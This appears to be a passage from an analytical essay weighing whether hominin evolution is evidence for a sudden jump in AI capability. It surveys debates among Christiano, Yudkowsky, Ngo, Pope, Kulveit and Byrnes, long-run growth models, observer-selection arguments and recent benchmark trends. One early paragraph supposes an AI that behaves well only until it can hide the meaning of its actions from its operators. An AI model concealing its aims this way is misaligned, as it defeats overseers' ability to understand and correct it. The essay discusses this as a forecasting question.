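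The inference is sound, but Christiano's explanation already includes simple changes with large effects. He and Yudkowsky disagree about whether people looking for such changes would find them early, while their systems were still weak, or late and all at once. We can't learn the answer from hominin evolution, because nobody was looking for such changes then. Yudkowsky concedes that progress in generality should look at least somewhat different when developers aim at it, and he mentions GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as a system with a broad but shallow ability that no animal has.

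He also applies his point about precursors to AI. An AI that could hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators would have good reason to behave well, whereas one that could hide everything might not. Developers could therefore improve an AI's ability to hide meaning smoothly and still see its behaviour change abruptly. But this requires an AI with something to hide, and the Moon landing is no evidence about whether AIs will have anything to hide.

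### Would developers miss a simple improvement?

In 2020 Ngo examined Christiano's objection by asking whether simple changes could have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and whether AI developers will keep finding every simple change that would make their systems much more useful. He put the probability of yes at 50% for the first question and 30% for the second. A commenter pointed out that Christiano's objection needs both answers to be yes, which has a probability of 15% if the two are independent, and asked why Ngo had not moved much further towards Yudkowsky's view. Ngo replied that after breaking the question down so many times, he was no longer confident that he was arguing about the right thing.

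Chimpanzees might have little culture because culture is of little use to an animal that copies badly. If each learner gets a skill right 90% of the time, the skill lasts about ten generations on average before someone gets it wrong. At 95% it lasts about twenty. Small gains in accuracy would then bring ever larger benefits, and the rise of culture would have been abrupt even if selection had favoured it throughout. A commenter objected that some skills are easier to copy than others. An animal that copies slightly better might learn to fish but still not to build a house, so the number of skills it can keep would grow gradually as copying improved.

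The explanation that supports Christiano's view is that natural selection failed to favour cultural skills. Language helps a speaker only if others understand it, and helps listeners only if the speaker is honest, so a single animal born with a talent for language might have no more offspring than its neighbours. Ngo gave this explanation a probability of 45% and the copying explanation 40%, though he noted that altruism faces the same obstacle and has evolved many times, often starting among relatives. He gave the remaining 15% to the possibility that cultural skills are complicated and depend on other abilities that had to evolve first.

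Ngo also proposed a thought experiment in which people breed monkeys for thousands of generations, each time choosing those that seem to be making the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah thought the monkeys would get there much more smoothly than humans did, while Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking they wouldn't. AI development resembles this breeding programme more closely than it resembles the evolution of wild apes.

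Ngo pointed out that whole fields of developers can overlook a good idea. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book on the limits of simple neural networks, and many AI researchers then dismissed the approach for years. Such a delay could matter more in AI than elsewhere because computing power keeps growing. If an idea works better with more computing power, finding it ten years late produces a bigger jump than finding it on time. Developers also can't always train for what they want. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict the next piece of text and hoped that useful skills would follow. This is a little like natural selection, which favored survival in apes and eventually produced humans capable of engineering.

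Shah answered that Ngo had misunderstood Christiano's objection, which doesn't rely on developers being cleverer than natural selection. Even if developers searched just as blindly, Shah would still expect gradual progress as long as they judged each system by how useful it was. To restore the analogy, Ngo would have to show that developers do not select for intelligence. GPT-3's development supports Shah's view. Its training rewarded prediction, but people decided whether to build a larger version based on what the current one could do.

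However, developers who select for usefulness keep the improvements they find, and the next one could still be large. People who made explosives had always wanted more powerful ones, yet nuclear weapons arrived far ahead of the trend. Shah himself mentions them as a case where deeper understanding led to a jump. Christiano's objection is therefore a reason not to count hominins as evidence for a jump, but the history of technology still suggests that the chance of one is low rather than zero.

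Soares thinks the argument over jumps in a system's learning misses the main point. In 2018 he said he expected the largest gains to come from new systems with steeper learning curves, rather than from existing systems moving further along theirs. AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go, learned faster because its designers had taken apart and rebuilt an earlier program. It did not leap ahead at any one moment of its training. Grace replied that she had always meant a jump from one system to the next. On that definition, the gains Soares expects could well be a jump, but they would come from engineers redesigning a system, and natural selection has no real equivalent of that.

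### Learning from people and working beside them

By the time of his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Ngo had a more specific objection. He attributed the gap between humans and chimpanzees to larger brains, a rich culture, and a set of small adaptations that make human infants attend to speech and imitate people. He doubted that the brain's basic methods had changed much, because the two species' brains are so similar and the lines split so recently. If he is right, much of the hominin gain came from getting access to culture. Language models train on a large share of what people have written, so they have that access from the beginning, and getting it can't cause sudden gains later.

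Ngo predicted that chimpanzees with the same adaptations, raised among people, could do a range of manual jobs and perhaps operate machinery. Apes such as Gua and Kanzi grew up among people but lacked the adaptations, so their limited progress doesn't refute this prediction. It also gives the prediction little support, because one would expect the same result if humans were also better at reasoning.

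Yudkowsky, who allows that communication or culture may have been the human threshold, replied that complicated histories usually contain thresholds, and that we should "guess some weird thresholds will also pop up" in the history of AI. He said people think AI will be simpler only because they don't yet know the details. One reason to expect AI to speed up more than humans did, he argued, is that a company can run a larger network or more copies of it, whereas nobody can add to a brain or join two together. Ngo answered that it was hard to improve a trained network's results by giving it more computing power while it ran. That was a fair point in 2021, but since 2024 developers have trained models that reason at length before they answer, and these generally do better when they reason for longer.

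A threshold that nobody can name in advance is hard to dispute and not much use for forecasting. Carl Shulman, another participant, suggested a definite one. Long projects require many correct steps in a row, so a small fall in the error rate could have a large effect. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a hundred steps without a mistake in 37% of attempts. At 99.9%, it will do so in 90%. This looks like a threshold for any one project, but projects come in all lengths, so the range of possible projects grows steadily if the error rate falls steadily. In this example, a tenfold fall in the error rate raises the number of steps the AI completes half the time about tenfold, from about 69 to about 690.

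Ngo also argues that the effects of AI will grow gradually, because people will do whatever AI systems can't, and each improvement will add to what people and machines already achieve together. Early humans had no other intelligent species to help them. Ngo thinks they would have developed more gradually if one had been around to teach them.

Yudkowsky largely agrees, but he takes this as one more reason to expect steady economic growth until AI can do without people, and a sudden effect after that. A simple example shows how both could be right. Suppose a project has ten steps, each of which takes a person 40 hours and an AI one hour. People working alone need 400 hours. Handing the first step to an AI brings this down to 361 hours, a saving of about 10%. When the AI does nine steps, the project takes 49 hours. Handing over the last step cuts that to 10 hours, which makes the work almost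 five times as fast. The need for human help therefore keeps the early gains small and leaves a large one for the end. Across a whole economy the effect would be less abrupt, because AI would take over the last human step at different times in different kinds of work.

They also disagreed about which abilities could come before general ability. Ngo imagined a species with only the general intelligence of chimpanzees, but as well adapted to abstract reasoning as chimpanzees are to the forest, and thought it would do science better than humans. Yudkowsky found this hard to picture. He expected AI without much general intelligence to remain worse at real research than even unintelligent humans. But he was quite willing to believe that an AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, before AI became a mortal danger. He considered designing tiny machines that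 could build other machines a problem of a different order. An AI's success in mathematics would therefore do little to change his mind about premise 4, though such an AI would be an example of the useful weaker systems that Christiano predicted.

### The genetic bottleneck

Pope (2023) makes the most detailed case against the analogy in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, which won first prize in a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. As Ngo also noted, genes carry very little of what an animal learns, so its young have to start again. Pope's case starts from this limit, called the genetic bottleneck.

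Pope estimates how much learning was lost. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a 20-year generation, while natural selection adjusts the species once. If people pass on just one ten-thousandth of what they learn, that is still worth about 120,000 adjustments per generation, so culture would move roughly 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

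The estimate treats one adjustment in one brain as equal to one generation of selection across a population, and nobody knows how to compare the two. But even if the result is a thousand times too high, culture is still a hundred times faster. Pope argues that individual brains improved gradually throughout, and that human progress sped up when people began passing on some of what they learned instead of losing it all, as every earlier generation had, which is a gain a species can make only once.

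AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate. To copy evolution, they would have to train millions of small networks for billions of steps each, delete them all, and carry over only a slight change to the next batch's settings. Instead, they put most of their computing power into one large training run. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power.

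Developers do start each new model from scratch, which looks somewhat like the death of a generation. Pope replies that reusing the old training would gain little, because each leading model takes several times as much computing power as the last. If each takes four times as much, for example, all the earlier models together used only a third as much as the newest one, so reusing their training would recover far less than a 100,000-fold gain.

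Pope compares drawing a general lesson from evolution to concluding that cars tend to explode because one carmaker's cars, which have landmines for hubcaps, do. He still considers a fast takeoff possible, either because AI systems take over AI research or because they collect their own training data, for instance by running biology experiments. But he expects it to be less abrupt than the human case, and he wants people to study those two processes directly. After the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticised the essay, Pope repeated in a comment on *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that he objects both to using the human jump as evidence for an AI one and to attempts to keep using evolution as a guide to other aspects of AI.

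One reader of the essay objected that human progress had sped up at least twice, once when modern behaviour appeared and again after farming began. People had been passing on knowledge for tens of thousands of years before they farmed, so a single escape from the bottleneck can't explain both. One could answer that people came to pass on a larger share of their knowledge, most obviously with writing. But then the human gain came in several stages and looks less like one reserve that opened all at once.

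Pope's comparison also leaves out what happens after training. A language model may work through thousands of steps to solve a problem, but the result is lost when the conversation ends unless someone saves it. Another reader asked whether the spread of models that reason this way had brought Pope back towards the evolutionary analogy. This loss looks like a bottleneck, and removing it might bring a considerable gain. But it is less complete than the loss at death, because developers can save a model's best work and train the next model on it, and a model can keep notes in a file.

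### Kulveit's doubts about the waste

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, replied to the essay after it won the prize. He thinks its account of evolution is somewhere between speculative and wrong. Animals pass things on in many ways besides genes. The young imitate their parents, the womb prepares them for conditions outside, and beavers inherit dams. In parts of a monkey's brain, about 10% of the neurons are mirror neurons, which fire both when the monkey does something and when it sees another do the same. Kulveit regards these neurons as machinery for copying behaviour on a large scale. If apes could already learn from their parents, it would be surprising for evolution to have left an enormous gain from such learning unused.

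The chimpanzees in Zambia that learned to work a peanut machine from a trained companion show that he is right that animals have ways to pass on learning, but not whether they can pass on enough of it. A commenter replied that a dam doesn't teach an animal how to build one, and that mirror neurons might help an animal to copy an action but not to understand why it works. Macaques, the monkeys in which researchers discovered these neurons, seldom imitate new actions. The commenter suggested a small correction to the argument, that animals pass on some learning but don't keep improving it from one generation to the next.

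Kulveit explains the human jump differently. A technique spreads only if each person who knows it teaches it, on average, to more than one other person, a threshold like the one in the fission example. Once ideas passed that threshold, they began to compete and evolve on their own, much faster than genes. This second evolution led to the use of fire, symbols and trade. In Kulveit's view, its start was the decisive event, and it could have happened without a sudden increase in how much information parents passed to their children.

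Evidence from present-day humans can't settle the question, because culture has been reshaping them for roughly ten thousand generations. Children are far better than young chimpanzees at absorbing knowledge, but that could be a result of culture rather than its cause. Kulveit compares this to chihuahuas, which differ from wolves in being harmless and loyal. It would be silly to conclude that chihuahuas came about because their ancestors had a lot of unused loyalty.

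To show how much depends on the cause, he imagines a world in which a certain string of 128 ones and zeros is a magic spell that gives any ape who repeats it a 50% advantage in survival and reproduction. Apes there could have excellent memories and teach their young everything they know, but there would be no jump until one of them came across the spell. If the human jump was like that, a similar discovery in AI could cause an equally sudden one, however efficiently developers use their computing power.

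Pope's conclusion follows only if we understand what caused the human jump, and Kulveit makes a good case that we don't. This also weakens premise 4, because we can't claim that AI development resembles hominin history in the respects that mattered without knowing why hominins improved so quickly. If Kulveit is right, the hominin case is weak evidence in both directions.

### Learning without a teacher

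Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, agrees with much of this criticism and tries to build a better analogy. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (Byrnes, 2025) compares the human genome to the code developers write, and a person's lifetime of learning to a training run. In this analogy, evolution corresponds at most to an automatic search for a few good settings.

Byrnes replaces evolution with a demigod called Ev. She designs human beings 100,000 years ago, gives them a powerful ability to learn and some sensible drives, tests them in Africa, and goes away. When she comes back in 2025, they have invented science and nuclear weapons with much the same brains and without anyone giving them better lessons. Language models also improved a great deal in the years before Byrnes wrote, but because people kept giving them larger networks and better training. He uses "sharp left turn"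 for the change from AI that needs such help to AI that can go on learning in any field by itself. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares had described the turn mainly by its results, as systems that come to reshape the world "in the way that humans reshape the world and chimps don't".

Learning of this kind requires new ideas, a way to pick out the good ones, and a way to keep them and build on them. Byrnes thinks Pope's essay focuses on how people pass ideas on and gives too little attention to how they pick out the good ones. AlphaZero could pick out good ideas about chess because the rules determine who has won. In mathematics, the program Lean can check whether a formal proof is correct. There is no such checker for law, economics or running a company. People manage without one because they have a sense of whether an idea is coherent, and this sense improves with practice. Mathematicians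 relied on it for thousands of years before proof checkers existed.

Byrnes grants that the models of early 2025 could often tell a good idea from a bad one. But they could keep what they learned only until the conversation ended, or until their developers trained them again. He had made a similar point in a comment on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, where he imagined locking a group of mathematicians in a building for a month with paper and pens. They would come out knowing more mathematics, without having received any new data.

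A reader replied that AI should still improve slowly, because extra computing power improves it so little. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that the computing power needed to train a model rises with the 20th power of its accuracy, so doubling the accuracy takes about a million times as much. Byrnes answered that this describes people building larger models, and that humans improved enormously over 100,000 years without any more computing power in their brains.

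This analogy is much closer to the Moon landing than the analogy with natural selection is, and it avoids Pope's objection because it doesn't depend on discarded lifetimes. But it only modestly supports a jump. Ev's humans could already learn without a teacher when she left, yet they spent about 88,000 of the next 100,000 years as foragers. If she had checked halfway through, she would have found better tools and some art, but no farms or towns. Progress can evidently be very slow as well as very fast among those who learn without a teacher. An AI might go through the same stages in far less time, but the history of hominins isn't evidence that it would.

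Byrnes also thinks a more gradual change, perhaps over a couple of years, is more likely than a single leap, and he expects people to waste that time. He thinks the change could still come in one training run with a better method.

Ev was also away for 100,000 years, while AI developers can check on their systems at any time. *A lens on the sharp left turn* uses this difference to connect the two accounts, describing both the wasted lifetimes in Pope's story and Ev's long absence as slack. It suggests that the danger lies in how much learning happens unsupervised. Byrnes takes the point seriously but doubts that testing a system before its release can give much confidence. An AI that ran a company would be worth having only if it kept working out things that nobody, including its testers, had foreseen. Close supervision would also do more to help people notice a jump than to prevent one.

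### Likenesses and differences

The strength of premise 4 depends on what we compare AI development with. Natural selection is a poor comparison because it did not consistently favor technological ability and animals kept very little of what they learned, and these are the two best-developed explanations of why hominin progress was abrupt. A human community that learns for itself is a better comparison, but such communities have mostly advanced slowly. The table lists the main similarities and differences that people have claimed.

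| Claim | Likeness or difference | Bearing on a jump in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Selection mostly ignored technology, while developers aim at usefulness (Christiano) | Difference | Against, though one discovery could still be very large |
| A few changes to a brain or a network can add many abilities (Yudkowsky) | Likeness | For, if developers find such changes late |
| Developers, like selection, can miss a simple improvement for years (Ngo) | Likeness | For, especially while computing power grows |
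| AI learns from human culture from the start (Ngo) | Difference | Against a repeat of the gain from culture |
| People do the work that AI can't (Ngo) | Difference | Against at first, but for when AI takes over the last human steps |
| Developers can enlarge and copy networks, but nobody can do this with brains (Yudkowsky) | Difference | For |
| Animals lost nearly all they learned, while developers concentrate on one large run (Pope) | Difference | Against |
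| A model forgets most of what it works out in use (Kulveit) | Likeness | For, if developers suddenly find a good way to keep it |
| Humans improved without a teacher, and AI may come to do so (Byrnes) | Possible future likeness | Weakly for, since humans took so long |
| Developers can watch their systems closely (*A lens on the sharp left turn*) | Difference | Little on its size, but more chance of noticing it |

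## How much a single case can show about trends

Even if AI development closely resembled hominin history, we would have only one such history to learn from. Premise 5 is that this one case is good evidence about the next. Yudkowsky dramatised a similar idea in "Surprised by Brains", a 2008 dialogue that Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

### What the observers got wrong

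Two imagined observers, a Sceptic and a Believer, have watched the universe up to the first hominins but have never seen an intelligence. The Sceptic supposes that brains might work 50% faster than natural selection, in which case they would need another eight billion years to catch up with it, and the Sun would swell up first. The Sceptic adds that animal brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without designing anything complicated, and that a handaxe is far simpler than a dividing cell. The Believer thinks brains that build on each other's work could design complex machines within centuries.

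The joke is that the Believer is too cautious as well, guessing at most that in a billion years' time brains might design a machine with a thousand parts in only ten years. NASA and its contractors took about six years to develop and fly the Saturn V, which had millions of parts.

The dialogue shows that a trend can fail after holding for a very long time. It can't show when or how often trends fail, because Yudkowsky knew the outcome and chose the one moment when the Sceptic was about to be wrong. Animals became common about 550 million years ago. If an observer had predicted every million years since then that brains would achieve no more in the next million years than in the last, the observer would have been right more than 500 times and badly wrong perhaps once or twice.

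Yudkowsky doesn't claim to know how often such jumps happen. In another essay from the debate, he says he is arguing from "a sample size of one, and an optimization process very different from human thought". He guesses that hominins went through a cascade in which better understanding of other minds led to language, language led to politics, and politics favoured even cleverer brains. He also says it is very hard to predict which developments will set off a cascade.

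Yudkowsky (2013) gives a better reason to distrust trends in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which is that their causes can change. His example is Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Human engineers produced that trend with brains that ran at the same speed throughout. Minds that ran a million times faster would live through the time between the birth of Socrates and the death of Alan Turing in about 21 hours, so it would be odd to expect them to take the usual eighteen months over the next generation of chips. This is a good argument, but it depends on what makes chips improve and doesn't rely on the hominin case.

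### Hanson's classes of events

Hanson argued in the debate that forecasts should rest on classes of similar events. Psychologists call a simple version of this the outside view. For example, people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately by recalling when they finished last year than by planning it shop by shop. Hanson relied on categories that economists had tested on many other cases of innovation and growth, and estimated a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10%.

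One of Hanson's comparisons was with Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. The team produced the mouse and a working hypertext system, and demonstrated them to a thousand computer professionals in 1968. Engelbart lost most of his funding a few years later, and his team never gained a large lead over others. Hanson's explanation was that a tool needs thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

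Yudkowsky called the comparison between Engelbart's mouse and a self-improving AI "flabbergasting". He thought the only event of comparable size was the appearance of the first molecule that could copy itself. Hanson's method is weak here because the choice of comparison class largely determines the forecast. The Moon-landing argument has the same weakness, since it compares AI only with hominins. By 2013 Yudkowsky was warning against "selecting one particular historical curve to anoint as characteristic of the intelligence explosion". He wanted a causal model that would explain all the known growth curves at once.

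Hanson also tried to test Yudkowsky's view against history. Yudkowsky had said that the great accelerations came from changes in the optimising process, such as the arrival of human brains and culture. If so, Hanson reasoned, the arrival of humans should have raised growth rates far more than farming or industry did, but the three increases look similar in size. Yudkowsky replied that growth is the wrong measure of optimisation. A wolf that hunts 20% better but burns 10% more energy is a better design, yet the wolf population may shrink as that design spreads. This defence is reasonable, but it means that records of growth can't support his view either.

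### Three eras or one curve

Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, used 54 estimates of world output going back two million years. The early figures are estimates of population, since nearly everyone then lived close to subsistence. He found that output had grown at a few steady rates, switching rapidly from each to the next. The rounded figures in the table are from his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*.

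| Era | Time for output to double | Speed compared with the era before | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | – | 9 |
| Farming | 900 years | About 250 times | 7 |
| Industry | 15 years | About 60 times | 10 by 2008 |

On this reading, the rise of humans began the first of three eras, so it is not a unique event. The switch to farming took a few thousand years and the switch to industry took a few centuries, in each case less time than output had previously needed to double. Both switches were very large changes of slope. Hanson expected another switch of the same kind to make output double every week to a month. That doesn't quite follow from his figures, since fifteen years divided by 250 is about three weeks and fifteen years divided by 60 is three months. His shorter range fits a different version of the model, in which industry's underlying doubling time is about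 six years.

Hanson was cautious about the pattern. In the summary of a later version of his paper, he wrote only that it "weakly suggests" a new era within a century, and in 2008 he put the chance that the series would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half. One of his calculations had already failed when he published it. Under his preferred model, the industrial era would have ended in 1976 or 1996 if it had lasted for as many doublings as either of the two earlier eras.

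David Roodman, writing for Open Philanthropy in 2020, instead treated the same history as one accelerating curve. In this view, a larger economy grows faster because it has more people and resources to produce new ideas. If the growth rate is proportional to output, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Doublings of 1,000, 500, 250 years and so on never add up to more than 2,000 years, so the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. No real quantity can become infinite, so something must slow the growth first. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this type to world population, and it reached infinity on 13 November 2026.

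The doubling times listed in Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth* give some support to both readings. World output took about 1,000 years to double after AD 1, then roughly 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. This gradual speed-up looks more like one curve than a switch between two steady rates. But the doubling that ended in 1975 was the fastest, and later ones have taken 20 years or more, which looks more like Hanson's steady industrial era. Hanson's sum of four exponentials has an average error of 1.8%, against 10% for the best single hyperbola, but this is less impressive than it sounds because his sum has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has two or three.

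The data may be too poor to support either reading. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, found good evidence that growth rose sharply around the Industrial Revolution, but not that it had been rising in step with the size of the economy for thousands of years beforehand. The early figures are often little better than guesses. If the records show that output doubled between AD 1 and AD 1000, but the first figure is wrong by a factor of two, then output actually either stayed flat or quadrupled. In a reply to Garfinkel, someone who had published a model of such accelerating growth conceded that "the data are so bad" that we may learn no more from elaborate mathematics than from verbal debate.

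The oldest era, which matters most for the Moon-landing argument, has the worst data. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson calls the figures for foragers and early farmers "pretty poor". His foraging rate depends on about three population estimates: 10,000 people two million years ago, half a million about 750,000 years ago, and four million just before farming began. Geneticists had said only that they could not reject steady growth over that time, which does not show that growth was steady.

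Even with perfect data, three eras would contain only two transitions. In the thread archived under *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies*, Holtz asks how anyone can infer a law from "just two particular transitions in all of human history". The forecaster Ege Erdil replies that assuming present growth will continue needs justification too. Erdil is right that every forecast needs some model, but a forecaster whose model is built on two transitions should be very unsure of it.

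Which reading is right affects how surprising the human case was. If Roodman is right, an observer with the correct curve would have expected the acceleration, just as the Great Eastern looks far less surprising when the trend is a hyperbola. If Hanson is right, there were real breaks, but the later ones don't resemble one AI leaping ahead of everyone. In a comment on "Surprised by Brains", he noted that the first hominins kept their advantage because chimpanzees could not acquire their genes, while farming and industry spread by imitation. Yudkowsky replied that AIs might copy improvements from one another, but people could not install a better algorithm in their own heads.

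### A calculation with invented numbers

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how far one case should change someone's mind. In an example with invented numbers, someone starts with odds of 1 to 4, or a 20% probability, that general ability usually brings a jump in capability. They then consider that capability jumped sharply in humans, the one species known to have acquired general ability. They think this had a 90% chance of happening if general ability usually brings a jump, and a 30% chance if it doesn't. The human case is three times as likely on the first view, so the odds triple to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%.

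The result depends heavily on the second of those chances. If cumulative culture would probably have produced the same break anyway, the chance of seeing it without a general tendency to jump might be 80%. The ratio is then 0.9 to 0.8, and the probability rises only to about 22%. Someone who can't decide between 30% and 80% should use the average, 55%.

| Chance of the human break if general ability usually brings a jump | Chance if it doesn't | Probability of the first view, starting from 20% |
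|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 82% |
| 90% | 30% | 43% |
| 90% | 55% | 29% |
| 90% | 80% | 22% |

As the first row shows, a single case can be strong evidence if it would otherwise have been very unlikely, so having only one example is not enough to reject premise 5. But several good explanations of the human case don't require a general tendency to jump, including culture and Christiano's point that selection began to favour something new.

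The 90% is also generous, given how long people with modern brains lived as foragers. The starting figure of 20% is just as open to dispute. AI Impacts found that large jumps are rare in the history of technology, which is a reason to start lower, but few of the inventions it studied resembled a new kind of mind.

### Whether observers can trust their own case

In a 2012 paper, Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom analysed a further difficulty with evidence from human evolution. Even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, everyone who wondered about it would live on one of those planets. Its evolution on Earth is therefore poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily.

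This kind of selection can also distort how quickly events seem to happen. Yudkowsky gives an example in his summary of the paper, which builds on earlier work by Hanson. Many lockpickers each have five hours to open five locks. Some locks would take ten hours on average and others a hundred, so nearly everyone fails. The lucky few who succeed spend about 50 minutes on each lock and finish with about 50 minutes left. The hundred-hour locks take them hardly any longer than the ten-hour ones. If they looked only at their own times, they would badly underestimate how hard the locks were.

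The rise of humans was probably too fast to be one of these hard locks. If it was one, its speed could be an illusion of the same kind, but hard steps should be spread fairly evenly over a planet's history. With five of them in five billion years, the average gap would be over 800 million years. Hominins split from the chimpanzee line seven million years ago, and the chance that a particular step took that long or less would be about 0.7%. For the 50 million years or so that Yudkowsky allows from mouse-like ancestors to humans, the chance would be about 5%. A hard step more likely came earlier, perhaps at the origin of life or of complex cells.

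Observer selection also affects the last step, from general ability to rockets. Suppose that 90 of every 100 species with general ability eventually build rockets and computers if one theory is right, and 30 if another is. Only those species can argue about AI, so every species that does will find that its own ability led to rockets. Philosophers disagree about whether this finding is evidence for the first theory. Some say it isn't, because such a species was bound to find itself among the successes. Others say it is, because there would be three times as many such species if the first theory were true.

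That disagreement is about whether a species ever gets as far as rockets, not how abruptly it gets there. A species that took 50 million years to get from stone tools to rockets could argue about AI just as well as we can. Observer selection therefore greatly weakens the human case as evidence that intelligence is easy to produce, but weakens it much less as evidence about how suddenly intelligence arose.

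### Why Apollo adds no second case

Counting the Moon landing as a second example alongside the rise of humans would count the same evidence twice, because Apollo is one of the achievements that made the rise of humans look like a break. In the calculation above, a second independent case with the same ratio of three would raise the odds to 9 to 4, or 69%. But once a species has long-range missiles, computers and two rival superpowers, it is about as likely to reach the Moon whether or not general ability usually brings jumps. The ratio for Apollo is therefore close to one, and the probability stays at 43%.

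Vaccines, nuclear reactors and jet airliners are not independent cases, since they all came from the same kind of brain and largely from the same body of knowledge. The Soviet and American space programmes were not independent either, since both built on the V-2. The separate civilisations of Eurasia and the Americas are closer to a repeated experiment. But because their people inherited modern brains from common ancestors, they count as two trials of what culture can do and only one of what general ability can do.

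A second case would need another species that acquired general ability independently. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours and died out about 40,000 years ago without farming or writing. We don't know whether they had general ability, so we can't count them as a case in which it produced no sudden jump. Even if they had it, our own ancestors weren't farming or writing by then either, and nobody can say what Neanderthals would have done with another 40,000 years.

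## What the record of AI progress shows about jumps

There is no other species to study, so AI is the closest thing to a second case. Its record is short, but researchers have measured its progress far more closely than anyone can measure that of hominins. The record also bears directly on the strong conclusion, that capability will at some point rise suddenly above its trend.

### Two composite measures

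The Epoch Capabilities Index combines dozens of tests into one scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, set the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Epoch AI warns that old scores can shift when new results come in, because a statistical model estimates the difficulty of every test and the ability of every AI system at the same time.

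The best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI. In a later analysis, with data into the summer of 2026, Epoch AI estimated a steady rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before they answer. Models without this feature improved by 6 points a year.

This is a clear change of slope, and AI Impacts' formula can be used to check whether there was also a jump. The best score was 130.0 in June 2024 and 142.7 in December, after OpenAI's reasoning model o1 came out. That gain took six months and would have taken 19 at the old rate, so the first reasoning models put the index about 13 months ahead of the old trend. GPT-4 may have been a slightly bigger step in March 2023. It scored about 13 points more than GPT-3.5 Turbo, and no other model beat it for almost a year.

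Both steps fall far short of the ten years of progress that AI Impacts requires. At the present rate, a ten-year jump would be a gain of 140 points in one release, about three times the gain from GPT-4 to the best model of November 2026. But that threshold suits bridges and ships better than AI, because an AI jump of only two years could catch people badly unprepared.

The newest scores are a little above the line. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives 173.4 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 169.8 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, and growth of 14 points a year would bring that to about 168 by mid-November. Fable 5.2 is therefore four or five months ahead of the trend. This could be the start of another change of slope, but Epoch's range for Fable 5 alone runs from 159 to 166. The scores also may not be fully comparable, because Epoch moved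 the index to a new statistical method at around this time (Barry 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*).

An average over dozens of tests will also hide a jump in any one ability. Because an index point has no natural meaning, a straight line on the index doesn't show that the effects of AI are growing at a constant rate.

METR, a research group that tests how much AI systems can do by themselves, uses a measure that is easier to interpret. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. In January 2026, METR switched to a larger set of tasks, and its estimate of how quickly the time horizon had doubled since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models were the same (METR 2026). The estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. For models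 since 2024 alone, the estimated doubling time was 89 days.

GPT-4's horizon was under four minutes, and that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours. A steady doubling every four and a half months would produce this roughly 200-fold rise in three years without any jump.

The apparent doubling from GPT-5.2's horizon of 5.9 hours to the 12 hours of Opus 4.6, released two months later, may be mostly noise. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. The two models are also close on the 80% horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists 66 minutes for GPT-5.2 and 70 for Opus 4.6.

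METR considers time horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in the spring of 2026. METR also says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it lacks the capacity to measure every new model. In early October, the page's most recent logged update was from May, so METR's chart would not have shown a jump in time horizons over the summer.

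### Abrupt results on single tests

Individual tests look very different. ARC-AGI-3, from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules by trial and error. People can solve all of them. The table gives the best scores on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
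|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| By mid-November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% |

Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, called GPT-6 Astra a "meaningful step change", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The model beat the human standard for efficient play on 96% of levels. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own software, so the software around a model can account for a 37-point difference in scores.

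AI Impacts' formula can't be applied to ARC-AGI-3, because the test had no earlier trend. New tests nearly always start with low scores, since their designers look for problems that current models can't solve. A steep rise from zero is therefore to be expected on a successful new test, even if models improve at a constant rate.

Other measures did not jump at the same time. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reports that Astra performed about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a second composite measure. The Moon-landing argument is about general ability, and a sudden rise in it should raise scores on many unrelated tests at once. Astra's results look more like a large improvement in one kind of task.

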